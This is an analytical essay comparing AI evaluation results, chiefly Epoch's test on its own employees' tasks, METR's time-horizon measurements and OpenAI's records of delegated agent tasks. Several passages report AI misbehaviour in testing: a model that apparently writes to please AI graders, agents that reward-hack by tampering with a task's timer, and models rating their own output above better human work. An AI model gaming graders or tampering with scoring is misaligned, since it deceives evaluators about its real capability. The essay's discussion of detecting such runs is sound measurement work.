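| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

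If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index but did no better on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight and did much better on them.

Users' experience may explain this. Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, and most were negative. By his account, the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, and it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. Such a model would do better on benchmarks with precise instructions and automatic marking than on work that Epoch's staff graded by hand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

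Kan and colleagues agree that the model is unpleasant to use but think its critics don't have problems hard enough to need it. The model came first on GDPx, nearly three points ahead of Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues and the critics could both be right, since a model can be the best at difficult, well-specified problems and worse at a vague request for a chart, a difference that a buyer who looked only at the index would miss.

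Hong also says that in research tasks, several models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important result. Reusing ideas fits the fade-out version of the copying claim, that models do worse further from their training data. This is modest evidence, because much human research also starts from existing ideas, and mathematicians have seen models find new ideas when thousands of agents work on a single problem.

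The models also rated their own output above better work by people. An agent that can't identify the better of two charts won't fix a bad one by making more drafts. The same bias could distort any benchmark graded by a language model, because the model may give higher scores to writing like its own. Epoch avoided this by having people do the grading.

The results were better for research on data centres. Two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as Epoch expects from its employees. A company that already pays contractors for such work might find this more useful than the average score. Whether work counts as a failure also depends on the standard, since work that a research group wouldn't publish may be good enough for an internal memo.

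### What one employer's tasks can show

Even if a model fails all 11 tasks, that is too few to rule out that models could take over a useful part of the work. If a model could do 24% of all Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard, and Epoch picked 11 of them at random, there would be about a 5% chance that the model failed every one (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05). The 11 tasks also weren't a random sample, since Epoch had removed one for being too easy.

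The 17-point gap is more convincing if it varied little between tasks. With 11 tasks and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 12 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. A single attempt at each task also can't show whether a failure was bad luck or would happen every time.

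Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff research AI, write about it and publish charts in a house style, so its results may not generalise well to an insurance office or a school. Employees know what good work looks like in their jobs and can spot faults that an outside grader would miss. They may also mark a model down over matters of taste, or be slow to admit that it can replace them, although Epoch's decision to automate its basic charts suggests that it does recognise when a model succeeds.

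Epoch's test shows that a top score on a general index doesn't make a model a substitute for any office worker. It also counts against the claim that models have few uses, since the best one met about four-fifths of a demanding employer's requirements in work that ranged from design to data analysis. But measuring the share of office work that models can do without help would take much larger samples. Ho suggests that people in many other fields run similar tests on their own jobs, which would complement METR's tests of tasks that need judgement and the success rates recorded inside OpenAI.

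## METR's time horizons and OpenAI's records of its own agents

In November 2026, OpenAI and METR each published figures on how long a task AI agents can finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers real work that the company's researchers gave to agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two days later, updates METR's results on its own test tasks. METR's tests suggest that the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a week, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

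### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long human experts take, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

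The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the horizon in hours. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times you would have to double t to reach h. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half.

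Suppose, with invented numbers, that h = 16 hours and β = 0.7. A two-hour task is three doublings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−2.1)), or about 89%. The rate is 80% for a four-hour task and 33% for a 32-hour task. With this β, each doubling of length roughly halves the odds of success, from 8 to 1 at two hours to 4 to 1 at four hours. The model's 80% horizon is therefore four hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

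Time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore doesn't give the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task.

METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress between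 GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was easier than it looks on METR's chart. Current models have horizons well above 30 minutes.

### How METR decides how long a task takes

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 4 and 9 hours give √(4 × 9), or 6 hours. The professionals are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

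Where METR lacks reliable human times, as is common among the longest tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Measuring the rest would be expensive, since three people attempting one 40-hour task could spend three working weeks on it between them.

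*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in these times matter. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. Accounting for the failures lengthens the estimated task times and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

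The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would change if the error depended on task length. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

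The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and slightly to new testing software. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two figures come from mostly but not entirely the same models.

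Agents sometimes pass tasks by exploiting the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores. These decisions can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose a model passes 60% of 16-hour tasks, but a sixth of those passes are exploits. With β at 0.7, the horizon is 24 hours if the exploits count as successes and 16 hours if they count as failures.

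### METR's November update

By early 2026, the best models could do nearly all the tasks in METR's set. When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, METR has to use a handful of very long ones to estimate where its success rate would fall to half, and the lengths of many of those are guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

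The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. At this rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the two estimates agree. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that a much faster or slower trend would also fit.

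Progress was still faster than Cotra, a METR researcher, had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative.

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months, for models released from 2019 to 2025. Some coverage of the update wrongly gives the original figure as four months, which is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

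Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR would need for its own work. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. By either account, models are getting better at designing tests, but they are much further from replacing METR's researchers than a week-long horizon suggests.

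These results are more evidence for the moderate claim that models do better where answers are easy to check. But they come from only a few kinds of task, and METR's staff design tests for a living, so their standards are probably high. The philosophy task also has no answer key, so a model that disagrees with the people who set the reference scores will presumably lose marks even when its view is reasonable.

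### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a finished model). That is a difference of 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two ranges of length in October. On METR's curve with β at 0.7, a task would have to be about 11 times as long for success to fall from 79% to 25%.

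The agents did better at monitoring training runs than on inference code, the opposite of what we would expect if models did well only where answers are easy to check. A program can measure whether inference code is fast and gives the right output, while someone watching a training run has to judge whether an odd pattern matters. But the coding tasks may have been larger, and the monitoring may have been mostly routine. If nothing went wrong in four out of five runs, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 80% of the time. So the 79% for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents caught real problems.

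OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before. More than two-thirds of the researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity and is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

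In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Nobody had to make this trade, so the answer has the same weakness as those in METR's survey about salaries. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

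Researchers can have good reason to use an agent heavily even if its success rate is low. By the earlier formula for time saved, delegating a three-hour task that needs 10 minutes of instructions and checking saves time on average if the chance of success is above about 6%. At 46%, it saves more than an hour on average, provided that the researcher notices every failure.

### How large the gap is

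The two measures differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One at a time, on the same tasks | Whatever agents the researchers used that month |
| Tasks | A selected set, mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Research work that employees chose to delegate |
| Context | The instructions are meant to be complete | Success may depend on knowing the project |
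| Length | Time for a newcomer, measured or estimated | Estimated human time |
| Success | Automatic scoring, with human review of suspicious runs | Finishing without anyone stepping in |

METR's curve gives a rough estimate of the gap to be explained. If OpenAI's agents in October were as capable as GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of 40 hours, and β is still 0.7, the curve predicts 94% success on tasks of about 2.8 hours and 88% on tasks of about 5.7 hours. These lengths are the geometric means of the endpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour ranges, for which OpenAI's figures were 46% and 35%.

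A difference in models alone can't explain this. For the curve to predict 46%, the horizon would have to be about 2.4 hours, but METR's best estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 3.6 hours. So OpenAI's researchers would have had to use agents worse than what the company was selling 14 months earlier, which is hard to believe.

A stricter definition of success could explain most of the gap. METR's study of SWE-bench suggested that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. If an OpenAI researcher would also reject half of the passes on METR's tasks, the predicted 94% would fall to 47%. This almost matches OpenAI's figure, but only by coincidence, since the SWE-bench patches were mostly small repairs by much older models. But METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of automatically.

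Missing context alone might also explain the gap. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take someone new to the project several days, and METR bases its task lengths on newcomers. For the curve to predict 46%, the shorter tasks would have to take a newcomer about 47 hours, or 17 times as long as the insider. That difference is large but not absurd for a complicated project where important details are known only to the people working on it. An agent also lacks those details unless someone writes them down for it.

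Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. To explain the whole gap, about half of the shorter tasks and 60% of the longer ones would have to be impossible, which seems too many. A smaller share would still greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of tasks are impossible at every length, no model can be 80% reliable.

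Employees' choices about what to delegate could raise or lower the success rate. Researchers who hand over only routine chores will see more successes than a random sample of their work would produce. If they also try tasks that agents will probably fail, because a failed attempt takes them only ten minutes, they will see fewer. METR's trials with programmers had a related problem because some developers held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. OpenAI's success rates cover only delegated work, so they can't show how agents would do on the rest.

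The published figures are therefore strong evidence that weaker models don't explain the whole gap, and they make impossible tasks an unlikely explanation. They can't show how much of the gap comes from context, the definition of success, or the choice of tasks, because each could produce a gap of about the observed size.

### Whether the agents improved or the tasks changed

The cause of the rise since March is also unclear. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate. A shift from long tasks to short ones can't be the main reason, because the success rate rose a great deal for both.

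A shift in the kinds of work delegated could have had a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose a lab delegates only monitoring and inference coding, with constant success rates of 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers delegate many other kinds of work, and newer models have improved on fixed sets of tasks, so a change in the mix of work is very unlikely to explain all of the real rise. But a lab's success rate will rise in this way as it learns which jobs suit its agents.

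METR avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks. OpenAI could similarly rerun a sample of October's tasks with the agents its researchers had in March. If the older agents also finished about 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the improvement would have come from better delegation. The test would be harder to run on work that depends on the state of a project on a particular day, or on a conversation with a colleague.

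### Two ways to read the same records

Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam finds that 80% horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for equivalent models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for September's best models, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

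Two companies' records give very similar results, so something peculiar to OpenAI is less likely to be responsible. The comparison with METR is less solid. Naam estimated the long horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusted its older tasks. The ratio of 133 also compares the best models available with whatever OpenAI's researchers were using, and matching the models reduces it by a factor of four. Naam's critics also object to the use of the index and suggest that impossible tasks lower the internal figures.

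Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to METR's 3.6, but the 80% horizon hardly changes. The curve became flatter, with β falling from about 0.7 to 0.46, because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Perhaps more of the remaining failures had causes that don't depend much on task length, such as missing information.

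This calculation is fragile because two success rates are just enough to fit a curve, with no data left over to check it. The 80% values are also extrapolated far below two hours, although the 16 minutes for October is reasonably close to the 12 implied by Naam's ratios. Still, the same records could show both that agents are improving and that they can't be left unsupervised.

A milder reading is that METR's tests and OpenAI's records are both accurate but measure different things. METR had long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised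 that models fell short on open-ended work. On this reading, the gap is a problem mainly for people who take a week-long horizon to mean that a model can do a week of their own work.

This reading fits the evidence better than the idea that METR's chart is wrong. The chart shows that models improve quickly on a wide range of well-specified technical tasks, and OpenAI's agents doubled their completion rate on delegated two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. But Naam is right that forecasters can't apply a horizon measured on one kind of task to another. This limit matters most for predictions about AI research, which includes both long coding jobs and decisions about what to try next.

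Records from other companies don't resolve this question, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. That figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate. A company could have a high success rate and a low share if its researchers delegated very little.

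In early November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on progress directly. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also relied on the kind of task that models are best at. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the assessment, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.
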